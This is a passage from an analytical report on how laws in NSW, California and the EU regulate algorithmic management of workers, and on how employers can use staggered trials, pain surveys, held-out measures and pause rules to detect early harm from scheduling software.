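New South Wales has chosen a broader floor, which applies to every business. Its Digital Work Systems Act 2026 adds a section 21A to the state's safety law, and the legal magazine LSJ calls this Australia's first explicit safety duty aimed at digital work systems. When it announced the bill, the NSW Government listed four things that businesses must prevent these systems from causing:

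- unsafe workloads
- unreasonable performance tracking
- excessive surveillance
- discriminatory allocation of work

The state's general safety duty applies "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 21A makes clear that the duty covers digital systems. Employers can therefore take cost into account, at least when it is far out of proportion to the risk. A warehouse might successfully argue that it needn't hire ten more people to prevent one mild strain a year. It would have a much harder time justifying a refusal to reorder tasks if that prevented the same strain for free.

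As of May 2026 the government had not proclaimed a start date for section 21A, so employers in the state need to check whether the duty has begun. LSJ expects compliance to depend partly on whether a business can explain how its software allocates work in practice.

Several American states have regulated warehouse quotas more directly. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, bars large warehouse employers from imposing quotas that stop workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Employers must also give workers a written description of each quota and any penalty for missing it. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws.

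A quota can interfere with breaks without mentioning them. Suppose a picker has to average 300 items an hour and spends six minutes going to the toilet. If the software counts those six minutes as working time, the picker must work at a rate of about 333 items an hour for the other 54 minutes. Excluding the six minutes solves that problem, but AB 701 sets no maximum number of items, so 300 an hour may still be too fast for the picker's back.

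Quota laws also depend on agreement about what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and repeated that it has no fixed quotas. A law that covered any expected work rate, fixed or not, would avoid much of this argument.

### Measures that employers may not use

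Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The Act applies directly in every member state, so the ban took effect without national laws.

Non-binding European Commission guidelines explain what the ban covers. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, it applies to emotions such as happiness, anger and satisfaction, but only where a system infers them from biometric data such as a worker's face or voice. It doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text or detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, so a system may warn a pilot who is getting tired. A call centre may also track its customers' emotions by voice, but not its agents'.

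An employer can't avoid the ban by saying it wants to help. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines read the exceptions narrowly, so an AI system intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains illegal. CMS's list of emotions doesn't mention stress, and a vendor could argue that stress is a physical state like fatigue, but the guidelines' position on burnout makes that argument risky.

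The ban partly reflects doubts about whether emotion inference works. Those doubts seem justified given how poorly a smartwatch's stress scores matched students' own reports. But the preamble to the Act, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, also mentions the imbalance of power at work. A more accurate sensor wouldn't remove that objection and might strengthen it.

Platforms face a stricter rule under Article 7 of the Directive. Their automated systems may not process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or infer the worker's state of health. The rule has no medical or safety exception, and it protects self-employed people too. Platforms also may not collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, so they couldn't use a courier's watch to track the courier's sleep.

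From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' summaries, says that the law exempts tools used "to ensure safety" and sets penalties of up to $500 per violation. How much the exemption covers will depend on how broadly regulators read "safety", since a vendor might claim that any reduction in stress makes a warehouse safer.

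The table applies these bans to some possible measures. Several entries are interpretations that a court could reject, and a measure that these bans don't cover may still break other data protection rules.

| Measure | EU AI Act | EU Directive (platforms only) | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress inferred by AI from a worker's voice | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless for safety |
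| Stress score from a smartwatch | Probably unlawful if the formula counts as AI | Unlawful | Probably unlawful if the formula counts as AI |
| Mood inferred by AI from a written transcript | Outside the ban | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Fatigue inferred from a driver's face | Outside the ban | Doubtful, since it may reveal the driver's health | Probably lawful |
| A named worker's own stress rating, fed into the system | Outside the ban | Unlawful | Probably lawful |
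| Anonymous stress survey | Outside the ban | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Hours, pace or calls in a row | Outside the ban | Lawful | Lawful |

Some stress measures that a managing system could have used are therefore now illegal, or soon will be, even for an employer who wants to reduce stress. The AI Act bans software from inferring from a call-centre agent's voice that the agent is close to burnout, but it may allow software to reach the same conclusion from a transcript of the same call. This distinction is odd, because the agent has no obvious reason to mind one method less than the other. Cisco's burnout detection uses transcripts and call data, so it might fall outside the ban, depending on what else goes into the model.

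Article 12 of the Directive requires platforms to assess psychosocial risks, but Article 7 stops their automated systems from processing data on how individual couriers feel. Platforms can comply with both articles because psychosocial risks are features of the work rather than of the worker's mind. A platform could count how often the app allows less time than a typical ride takes, and how many couriers work six long days in a row. It could also have someone outside the company run an anonymous survey.

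The combination of rules is less satisfactory for the self-employed courier, because the platform is forbidden to measure the courier's stress and Article 12 doesn't require it to keep that stress low.

In practice, these bans push employers towards limits on hours and pace, and away from systems that adjust each person's work to a stress score. Losing those systems matters little for now, because the sensors are poor. If a much better sensor appeared, workers who trusted their employer might want to use it, but EU law would still mostly prevent that.

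### Who gets a say

The Directive gives platform workers a right to know much of what the system aims for. Platforms must disclose the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance. A courier could learn, for example, that lateness counts twice as much as customer ratings. Platforms must provide this information by the first working day, on request, and before any change that affects working conditions.

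The platform must also consult workers' representatives before decisions likely to introduce an automated system or change it substantially, and must involve them in evaluating the system's effects at least every two years. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. But consultation is only an exchange of views, so the platform can listen to objections and go ahead anyway. A German works council has considerably more power when it holds a veto.

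Individual workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision. They can also get a review of the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, with a written answer within two weeks. Only a human may suspend or terminate an account. Such protection seems needed. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one respondent in seven, were later cleared.

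Human review corrects an AI system's individual decisions more easily than it corrects the targets the system aims for. For example, California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires human oversight when an employer disciplines or fires someone, but doesn't ban software that manages people (Kobie, 2026, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*).

From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it wrong, misleading or incomplete, the employer must disregard it. An employer who goes ahead with the decision must notify the worker, who can then request a description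 of the data.

Suppose a warehouse expects 300 items an hour and its software recommends dismissing a picker who averages 240. The reviewer might find that the scanner was faulty, or that the picker had been handling heavy goods. But if the figure is right, the reviewer can corroborate it and the dismissal can go ahead. The law doesn't require anyone to consider whether 300 is a healthy rate.

A human check can also become a formality. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, while Amazon said that supervisors could override it. We can conclude little from that power without knowing how often supervisors used it. Regulators could learn more from SB 947 by asking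 employers what share of the software's recommendations their reviewers reject.

The penalties probably won't deter a large company. If an employer broke the rule in 300 dismissals, and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $150,000. Workers can't sue under either of the new California laws, so enforcement depends on public officials having the time and the will to pursue cases.

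A court can sometimes go further and reject the way a system scores people. In 2020 a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders because it cut their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The ruling is relevant to choosing a target because a reliability score that counts illness against workers rewards them for working while sick.

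The EU may soon extend some of these rights to ordinary employees. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the Quality Jobs Act, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. By 5 December, no reports had appeared that the Commission had adopted the act, and its contents remain uncertain. *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for the European Parliament, lists algorithmic management and health and safety among the five areas under consideration, but adds that the Commission may not propose new measures in all of them.

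Even a strong proposal wouldn't help workers soon. Parliament and the member states would have to approve it, and if it were a directive, each state would then need time to pass its own law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws, which most states have just missed, came five years later. At the same speed, warehouse pickers would get similar rights at the end of 2031.

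### Objections from employers and unions

Employers object to the burden of complying with these laws. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at the employment firm Ogletree Deakins, said of the California laws that "having 10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" isn't realistic. Newsom had accepted a similar argument in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 because it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The version he signed dropped the duty to tell workers in advance which systems would be used on them. That made the law easier to follow, but workers may not learn about a scoring system in time to challenge it before it harms them.

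A better objection is that terms such as "undue pressure" and "unreasonable performance tracking" are vague. They leave employers unsure whether a given pace is legal, and courts may disagree. A precise limit, such as a cap on items per hour, is clearer but doesn't account for heavy items or high shelves. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples with numbers and updating them as injury data come in.

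The rules also overlap. A delivery platform in the EU may have to follow the AI Act, data protection law, national safety law and the Directive for a single piece of software. Pape reports that the Commission could use the Quality Jobs Act to clarify how these rules fit together. In New South Wales, section 21A partly repeats the general safety duty, which already covered digital systems in principle. The repetition may still be useful if it leads inspectors to examine software they would otherwise have ignored.

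BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, argues that job quality is hard to assess, that jobs in Europe are generally good, and that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. It is also sceptical of an official framework for monitoring job quality. Job quality is indeed hard to measure, which is a good argument against a law requiring every employer to maximise one wellbeing score. It is a much weaker argument against minimum standards, because nobody needs a complete theory of job quality to see that a courier shouldn't have to ride dangerously fast.

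Unions think the rules have too many gaps. The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover pickers and call-centre agents with ordinary contracts. The AI Act may not cover them either because, as Stan points out, most of the software that manages workers isn't AI. Pape notes that where the Act applies to a high-risk system, it requires employers only to inform workers and ensure human oversight.

The European Trade Union Confederation therefore wants EU laws on algorithmic management and on stress at work. Finunions, the Brussels office of Finnish unions, insists in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that workers must have a say before new technology arrives. Its director, Susanna Salovaara, fears that the political climate will weaken any reform, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to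 implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws while implementing the Platform Work Directive. Under the Directive, implementing it isn't a valid reason to reduce existing protection, but somebody may have to go to court to enforce that.

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation is too weak, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. They want collective bargaining over the system's design and a duty to suspend systems that cause harm. Bargaining would suit the choice of target better than consultation does, because employers and workers have different interests in that choice and a bargain requires both to agree. It would help least in workplaces without unions, where legal minimums matter most.

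### What no law ranks

The laws protect the four kinds of wellbeing unequally. They set a minimum standard for health, which partly covers stress because psychosocial risks count as safety risks. However, employers may not use some of the tools said to measure stress. The laws protect autonomy indirectly, for example through the right to contest a decision. None of them requires employers to keep workers satisfied.

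The law puts health first only up to the minimum protection it requires. Suppose a delivery platform has dealt with every serious risk and has €100,000 left to spend on its couriers. It could allow longer delivery times, which would reduce strain a little further. It could let couriers refuse more orders without losing priority, which would give them more control. It could also pay a winter bonus, which might do most for satisfaction. The platform can legally choose any of these options or keep the money.

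Official definitions of job quality don't establish which measure should take priority when they disagree. Pape describes a framework from the EU's Employment Committee with 13 dimensions, including earnings, stress and work-life balance, while Eurofound uses seven. The European Parliament's December 2025 call for a directive on algorithmic management also mentions autonomy, mental health and work-life balance. Such lists can help a designer avoid omissions, but a scheduling system that has to choose between two rotas also needs weights or an order of priority.

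Lawmakers have good reasons not to rank wellbeing measures. Couriers, pickers and call-centre agents face different risks, and workers in the same job want different things. The Directive lets states allow unions and employers to negotiate their own arrangements on health and consultation, provided that they respect workers' overall protection, and such an agreement could include a ranking. If there is no agreed ranking, the employer decides which measures take priority. A court could rule that a platform had put undue pressure on its couriers, but it could not use these laws to decide whether the platform should spend its next €100,000 on giving them more time or more freedom to refuse work.

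## How to notice early that the measures are parting

An employer who spends spare staff time on longer breaks expects workers to be in less pain, but could be wrong. The software might set a faster pace between breaks, for example. To find out early, the employer has to plan the checks before the software starts:

1. Measure each kind of wellbeing for long enough to know its normal level.
2. Introduce the system at a few sites at a time, in random order.
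3. Track leading indicators, which move soon after conditions change, together with slower measures such as injuries.
4. Keep some measures out of the system's objective, so that they can serve as a check.
5. Compare groups of workers as well as averages.
6. Agree in advance how large a gap will pause the system, and who can order the pause.

No published case covers this whole procedure. But experiments in shops, factories and warehouses have used parts of it.

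### Starting at a few sites

A baseline needs to be long because wellbeing varies by chance and by season. At a site that averages 50 serious injuries a year, the count in any one year will typically differ from that average by about 7 (√50), or 14%. Averaging three years of counts reduces that error to about 8%.

Comparing sites that have the software with sites still waiting for it helps separate its effects from those of other changes, which even a good baseline can't do alone. Suppose the share of workers reporting pain each week rises from 30% to 36% after sites start using scheduling software in November. If it also rises from 31% to 35% at the waiting sites, the Christmas rush probably explains 4 of the 6 points. Drawing lots to decide which sites get the software first stops the employer from starting with the best-run ones.

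The clothing retailer Gap ran an experiment like this on schedules. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes the nine-month trial in 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago. Gap's scheduling software generated rotas as usual, but managers in randomly chosen stores overrode them to give staff steadier hours. Those stores also got a shift-swapping app and some extra staff time. Sales rose by 3.3% while labour hours fell by 1.8%.

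The effects on workers were less consistent. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) found that sleep quality improved by 6% to 8%, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. The margin of error is 0.04 to 0.36 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The simplest analysis found no clear change in stress, and few workers got more hours. An employer who tracked only sleep would have thought the change more successful than one who tracked only stress.

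The researchers surveyed workers once before the change and once about seven months later, which is too seldom to give an early warning. Gap had also introduced two weeks' notice of schedules and ended on-call shifts in all its stores at once. Workers liked both changes, but the researchers couldn't measure their effects because there were no stores left for comparison.

A warehouse trial comes closer to the full procedure, although it tested staff committees rather than software. *The Fulfillment Center Intervention Study* (Kelly, Siebach and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan. An American retailer let some of its 24 fulfilment centres set up committees where workers and supervisors dealt with complaints about safety, workflow and treatment. The researchers first surveyed workers, then grouped the centres by size and technology and randomly chose which in each group would have committees.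 The centres started in three batches over a year. Surveys after 6 and 12 months covered distress, burnout, satisfaction, pain and control over work, and the researchers also collected official injury records.

*Effectiveness of a Participatory Voice Intervention on Psychological Well-Being Among Warehouse Workers* (Siebach, Diaz-Linhart and colleagues, 2026) compared centres that had committees with centres that didn't. At the start, 51% of workers had moderate or severe psychological distress. Average distress was lower at the centres with committees after six months, but there was no significant difference after a year. MIT Sloan's *Can giving low-wage workers more of a voice on the job improve* gives two possible reasons: some centres didn't keep the committees going properly, and the company launched other programmes that may have helped workers everywhere. An employer who stopped measuring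 at six months would have missed the change.

Waiting sites usually get the new system eventually, which limits how long they can serve as a comparison. *A participatory physical and psychosocial intervention for balancing the demands and resources* (Gupta, Wåhlin-Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned Danish trial in which the comparison groups would receive the programme in the second year. That is fair to the workers, but nobody could use those groups to detect a harm that takes two years to develop. An employer who expects slow harms, such as back damage, should keep a few sites waiting longer.

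Amazon's ergonomists planned a trial of this kind for software that limits picks, but it seems never to have gone ahead.

### Seven months or one week

A warehouse with 1,000 workers and 5 serious injuries per 100 workers a year would have 50 serious injuries a year, or about 4.17 a month. If a new scheduler raised the rate by half, there would be 6.25 a month.

The injury records won't reveal this quickly, because monthly counts vary by chance. If injuries happen independently, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its expected value. A one-sided 5% test raises the alarm when the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the new average has to be above that line by 0.84 of its own standard deviations. Over *m* months, this requires

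**(6.25 − 4.17) × m = 1.645 × √(4.17m) + 0.84 × √(6.25m)**

Dividing both sides by √m gives √m = 5.46 / 2.08 = 2.62, so *m* is about 6.9 months. After seven months the employer would expect 29 injuries at the old rate and 44 at the new one, and the alarm would go off at 39.

Now suppose that 30% of workers normally report pain in a weekly survey, and that the scheduler raises this to 36%. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share who answer yes. The number of answers needed for the same 80% chance is

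**n = [(1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.36 × 0.64)) / (0.36 − 0.30)]² ≈ 370**

If at least 37% of the 1,000 workers answer, one week can be enough. The alarm would go off at about 34%.

The survey can work this fast only with a good baseline. The calculation treats the 30% as known, which is reasonable after several months of surveys. With only one earlier week for comparison, the employer would need about 760 answers in each of the two weeks.

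An employer with ten such warehouses could introduce the scheduler at all of them at once and detect the rise in injuries from their combined records in about three weeks instead of seven months. But ten times as many people would be exposed, so about 14 extra people would be seriously injured before the rise was detected, the same number as with one warehouse. The pain survey could reveal the problem at one site after a week, when the expected number of extra injuries is about 0.5.

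### When pain can stand in for injuries

The survey helps protect workers from injury only if pain is a good guide to injuries. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A cancer trial might take years to count deaths, so researchers measure whether tumours shrink instead. They call such a substitute measure a surrogate endpoint.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once researchers know how a patient's surrogate changed, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. In the warehouse, workers with the same history of pain should have the same injury rate under the old scheduler and the new one. A scheduler that sends more forklifts down busy aisles would fail this test, because a collision can injure someone who had no pain beforehand.

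Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several short-term measures into a forecast of a long-term outcome. They use older data to predict the outcome from the short-term measures, and then apply that prediction to people in a new experiment. The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the people who get the new treatment are comparable with those who don't, which random assignment ensures.
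- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, as in Prentice's test.
- **Comparability:** the short-term measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They used data from three places to forecast the programme's effect in a fourth, Riverside, where they set aside the long-term results. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits were enough for the forecast to come close to the actual effect over nine years.

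For the warehouse, suppose older records reveal that 12 in every 100 workers with weekly pain have a serious injury within a year, compared with 2 in every 100 without pain. With 30% of workers in pain, the overall rate is 0.30 × 12 + 0.70 × 2 = 5, as in the example. The index is then

**expected injuries per 100 workers = 2 + 10 × share of workers in pain**

If the share of workers in pain rises to 36%, the forecast is 5.6 injuries per 100 workers, an increase of only 12%. A 50% increase, as in the example, would require 55% of workers to be in pain. So the survey can detect much smaller problems than the injury records can, as well as detecting the same problems sooner. By the earlier formula, detecting a 12% rise from injury records would take about nine years.

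The index also helps identify harm that pain reports miss. Even if only workers in pain ever got injured, a rise in the share of workers in pain from 30% to 36% could explain at most a 20% rise in injuries. If injuries rose by half at the same time, either the scheduler would be hurting people in some other way or the yes-or-no question would be missing pain that was getting worse. Asking workers to rate their pain would help show which.

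Pain may not predict injuries this well. *Widespread pain*, a study of the general population, found that people with bothersome pain in many parts of the body had more than 12 times the odds of long-term sickness absence over the next four years. That is strong evidence that pain comes before a harm that develops more slowly, but absence isn't injury. The type of job also matters. *Threshold of Musculoskeletal Pain Intensity for Increased Risk of Long-Term Sickness Absence* cites research in which knee pain predicted long absences among eldercare workers but not among workers in general, so a warehouse should test its index on pickers before relying on it.

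The link between pain and injuries in older records could also be misleading. Workers who lift the heaviest goods may have more of both, in which case treating the pain wouldn't prevent the injuries. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to deal with such hidden common causes, which otherwise bias the forecast. The employer also can't test surrogacy if the old data don't cover the new scheduler and the new data don't include injuries, so it has to run the scheduler at some sites long enough to count them.

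A treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the late 1980s, researchers hoping to prevent sudden death in people who had had a heart attack tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but over about ten months 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo.

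Pain and injuries could diverge in the same way. If a warehouse started handing out painkillers, fewer workers would report pain, but some would keep lifting with a strained shoulder and injure it badly. If 24% reported pain, the index would forecast 4.4 injuries per 100 workers, but the true number could be 6.

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that three conditions together are enough to rule out the paradox. In the warehouse, these would be that workers in more pain have more injuries, that the new scheduler doesn't shift workers towards higher levels of pain, and that workers at any given level of pain have no more injuries under the new scheduler than under the old one. Handing out painkillers breaks the last condition, because a worker who reports no pain may now have an injured shoulder.

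An employer can check these conditions at the first sites, where it waits for the injury records, but at later sites it usually has only pain reports. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates how likely a surrogate that worked in one study is to mislead in another. Such estimates rely on their own assumptions, so they can't replace the injury records.

Technology companies have much more practice with this problem, because they test thousands of changes a year and care about results months later. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 tests, Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. But when Facebook stopped filtering out low-quality content for some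 users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern how much people use a product, and back pain may take longer to develop than boredom with an app. The companies also compare a measure with a later version of itself, whereas a warehouse would be using pain to predict injuries, which is a different measure. The experts' main advice to run at least a few long experiments still seems right for warehouses, because nothing else can establish whether the fast measure works.

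Rising pain is therefore a better reason to pause the system than falling pain is to declare it safe. Pain is also bad in itself, so a pause can be justified even if no injuries would have followed.

### Measures the system never receives

A held-out measure is one that the employer records but never gives the system as a target. If a scheduler's target is worker satisfaction, it may raise the score without improving the work. A pain survey that isn't part of the target is less likely to be distorted in the same way. If satisfaction rises while pain gets worse, the employer has a warning that the target is failing.

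The table gives one way to divide the measures in the example warehouse.

| Measure | How often | Does the system receive it? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, pace and missed breaks | Daily | Yes | Limits on the schedule |
| Satisfaction | Weekly | Yes | Part of the objective |
| Pain, exhaustion and control over pace | Weekly | No | Can trigger a pause |
| Resignations and sickness absence | Monthly | No | Prompt a closer look |
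| Serious and minor injuries, counted separately | Monthly | No | Can trigger a pause |
| Clinic records and interviews with leavers | Every six months | No | Check the other measures |

Engineers can turn a held-out measure into a target even if the software never receives the data. Suppose they try ten versions of the scheduler and keep the one with the lowest pain score. They have then optimised for that score, and the winning version's result is probably too good because of luck. An outside auditor should therefore keep the clinic records and report on them at fixed dates, not whenever someone wants to compare versions.

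The employer also needs to compare groups, since an average can hide a serious problem in one of them. Suppose the new scheduler raises the share reporting pain from 30% to 48% among 200 night workers and leaves the other 800 workers unaffected. The share across the site rises to only 33.6%, just under the level that sets off the alarm, so a week's survey would miss the problem more than half the time. If 74 of the night workers answer, a separate test of their answers would have about a 94% chance of detecting the increase.

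At Gap, Williams and colleagues found that steadier schedules reduced stress by 15% among parents and 9% among people with a second job, though the overall result was unclear. Those groups plausibly gain most from predictable hours. But the researchers were still exploring different groups when they reported this, so the finding needs to be confirmed in another trial.

### Who can pause the system

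The employer should set the trigger before the system starts, because afterwards managers will have money and reputations at stake and can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad week. The example warehouse might pause the scheduler if pain reports exceed 34% for two weeks in a row and have risen by at least 4 percentage points more than at the waiting sites.

Requiring two weeks in a row reduces false alarms. A 5% test repeated every week would give 2 or 3 false alarms a year even if the scheduler did no harm. If the weeks were independent, two false alarms in a row would happen only about once in eight years. In practice they will be more common, because many of the same people answer each week. Requiring two weeks also slows detection, since an 80% chance of detection each week means about a 64% chance of an alarm in the first two.

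How cautious the rule should be depends on how much a pause would disrupt work. If the site can switch back to the old scheduler overnight, a false alarm might mean a few days of slightly lower output. That seems minor compared with serious injuries, so the employer can accept more false alarms than a scientist would. If the old scheduler is gone, managers will resist every pause, so keeping it running for the first year is part of the safeguard.

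The person who can order the pause shouldn't have a bonus that depends on output. A safety officer or a representative elected by workers could order it, and neither should need the site manager's permission. The site manager could argue for restarting the system, but someone else would decide after seeing the data.

Medical trials often give a similar power to a data monitoring committee, a group of outsiders who can recommend stopping a trial that is harming patients. Kelly and colleagues decided that their warehouse trial didn't need one because the risk was low. That was reasonable for a trial of committee meetings, but it would be much less reasonable for software that sets the pace of work. Their published plan therefore has no rule for stopping, though it includes most of the measurements needed for an early warning.

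Pausing early also limits what an employer can learn. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies end obviously bad tests quickly, and therefore learn little about how well early signs predict long-term harm. If an employer pauses whenever pain rises among warehouse workers, it may never find out how many injuries would have followed. It should pause anyway, since nobody should let workers get hurt to improve a forecast. But if no injuries follow, the employer can't treat that as proof that the alarm was false.

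### How the alarm can fail

Workers may not report every injury. If they always report the same share, the count is too low but still rises when injuries rise. A fall in the share reported can hide that rise. Suppose workers used to report 80% of serious injuries, so 50 injuries produced 40 reports. If the true number rises to 75 but workers report only about 53% of them, the site still records 40.

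Comparing two sets of records can show how many injuries a site's log misses. If the log has 40 injuries, a clinic's records have 30, and 20 appear in both, then the log contains two thirds of the clinic's cases. If it also contains two thirds of all injuries, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together, the two lists contain 50 different injuries, so about 10 are in neither.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied this method to two national registers. Together they contained 82,949 different injuries, and the researchers estimated that about 13,500 more were missing from both. Under-reporting was 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard ones, so an employer who replaces permanent staff with temporary workers may see recorded injuries fall even if just as many workers are hurt. The method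 assumes that appearing in one register doesn't make an injury more likely to appear in the other. If people who tell their employer also tend to see a doctor, the true number of missing injuries is higher than the estimate.

Employers can also ask workers about this directly in a survey. Kelly and colleagues asked warehouse workers whether they had been injured, whether they had told management and, if not, why not. If workers answer that they feared a write-up, their employer knows what to fix.

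Falling response rates can hide a rise in pain. Suppose the share of workers in pain goes from 30% to 36%, but their response rate drops from 37% to 28%. If everyone else still responds at 37%, the survey will show 29.9% in pain, almost the same as before. The overall response rate will have dropped by only about 3 points, which few employers would notice.

Researchers can partly correct for missing answers. In the Gap study, where 48% of workers answered, the team used personnel records to estimate how likely each kind of worker was to respond, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds that seldom did. But these estimates were right for only about two thirds of workers, and personnel records don't include pain. A better remedy is to pick 50 people at random from those who didn't answer and have an independent interviewer contact them. The employer could also treat a drop in the response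 rate as a warning.

Pain reports, like satisfaction scores, can improve because the worst-off workers quit. Suppose 360 of the 1,000 workers are in pain and 80 of them leave. If 10% of their replacements are in pain, the share falls from 36% to 28.8%, below the original baseline. This could happen quickly, because 28% of workers at the retailer in the warehouse trial left within six months. The surveyor should contact everyone who leaves, ask them the same questions, and report results for the original group separately from the newcomers.

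Lower turnover can also make a good change look bad. MIT Sloan reports that employees at the warehouses with committees were 20% less likely to leave than in the year before. If some who stayed were unhappy workers who would otherwise have quit, they would have raised average distress at those sites. This might be another reason the benefit seemed to disappear after a year, although the published accounts don't test it.

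Checking many measures for many groups produces false alarms. With 5 measures and 12 groups, the employer makes 60 comparisons, and a 5% test will give about three false alarms each time. Testing each comparison at 0.05 / 60, or about 0.08%, would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it would reduce the chance of detecting the night workers' pain in a single week from 94% to about 59%. The employer would do better to choose in advance two or three comparisons that can trigger a pause, such as pain among night workers. A surprising result for any other group is a reason to check that group again with fresh answers the following week.

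Managers whose pay depends on the score can weaken even a good early warning. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms, where past experiments might show that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, the early number goes up without any reason to expect more activity later. A warehouse manager could raise survey scores in the same way by giving pickers an easy shift before each survey.

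The simplest remedy is not to tie anyone's pay to the measures that can trigger a pause. An outside auditor should run the survey, vary the day without notice and keep individual answers from managers. It should also compare the survey with records that managers can't easily influence. If pain reports fall at one site but its pickers visit the clinic with sore backs as often as before, the auditor has good reason to interview them.
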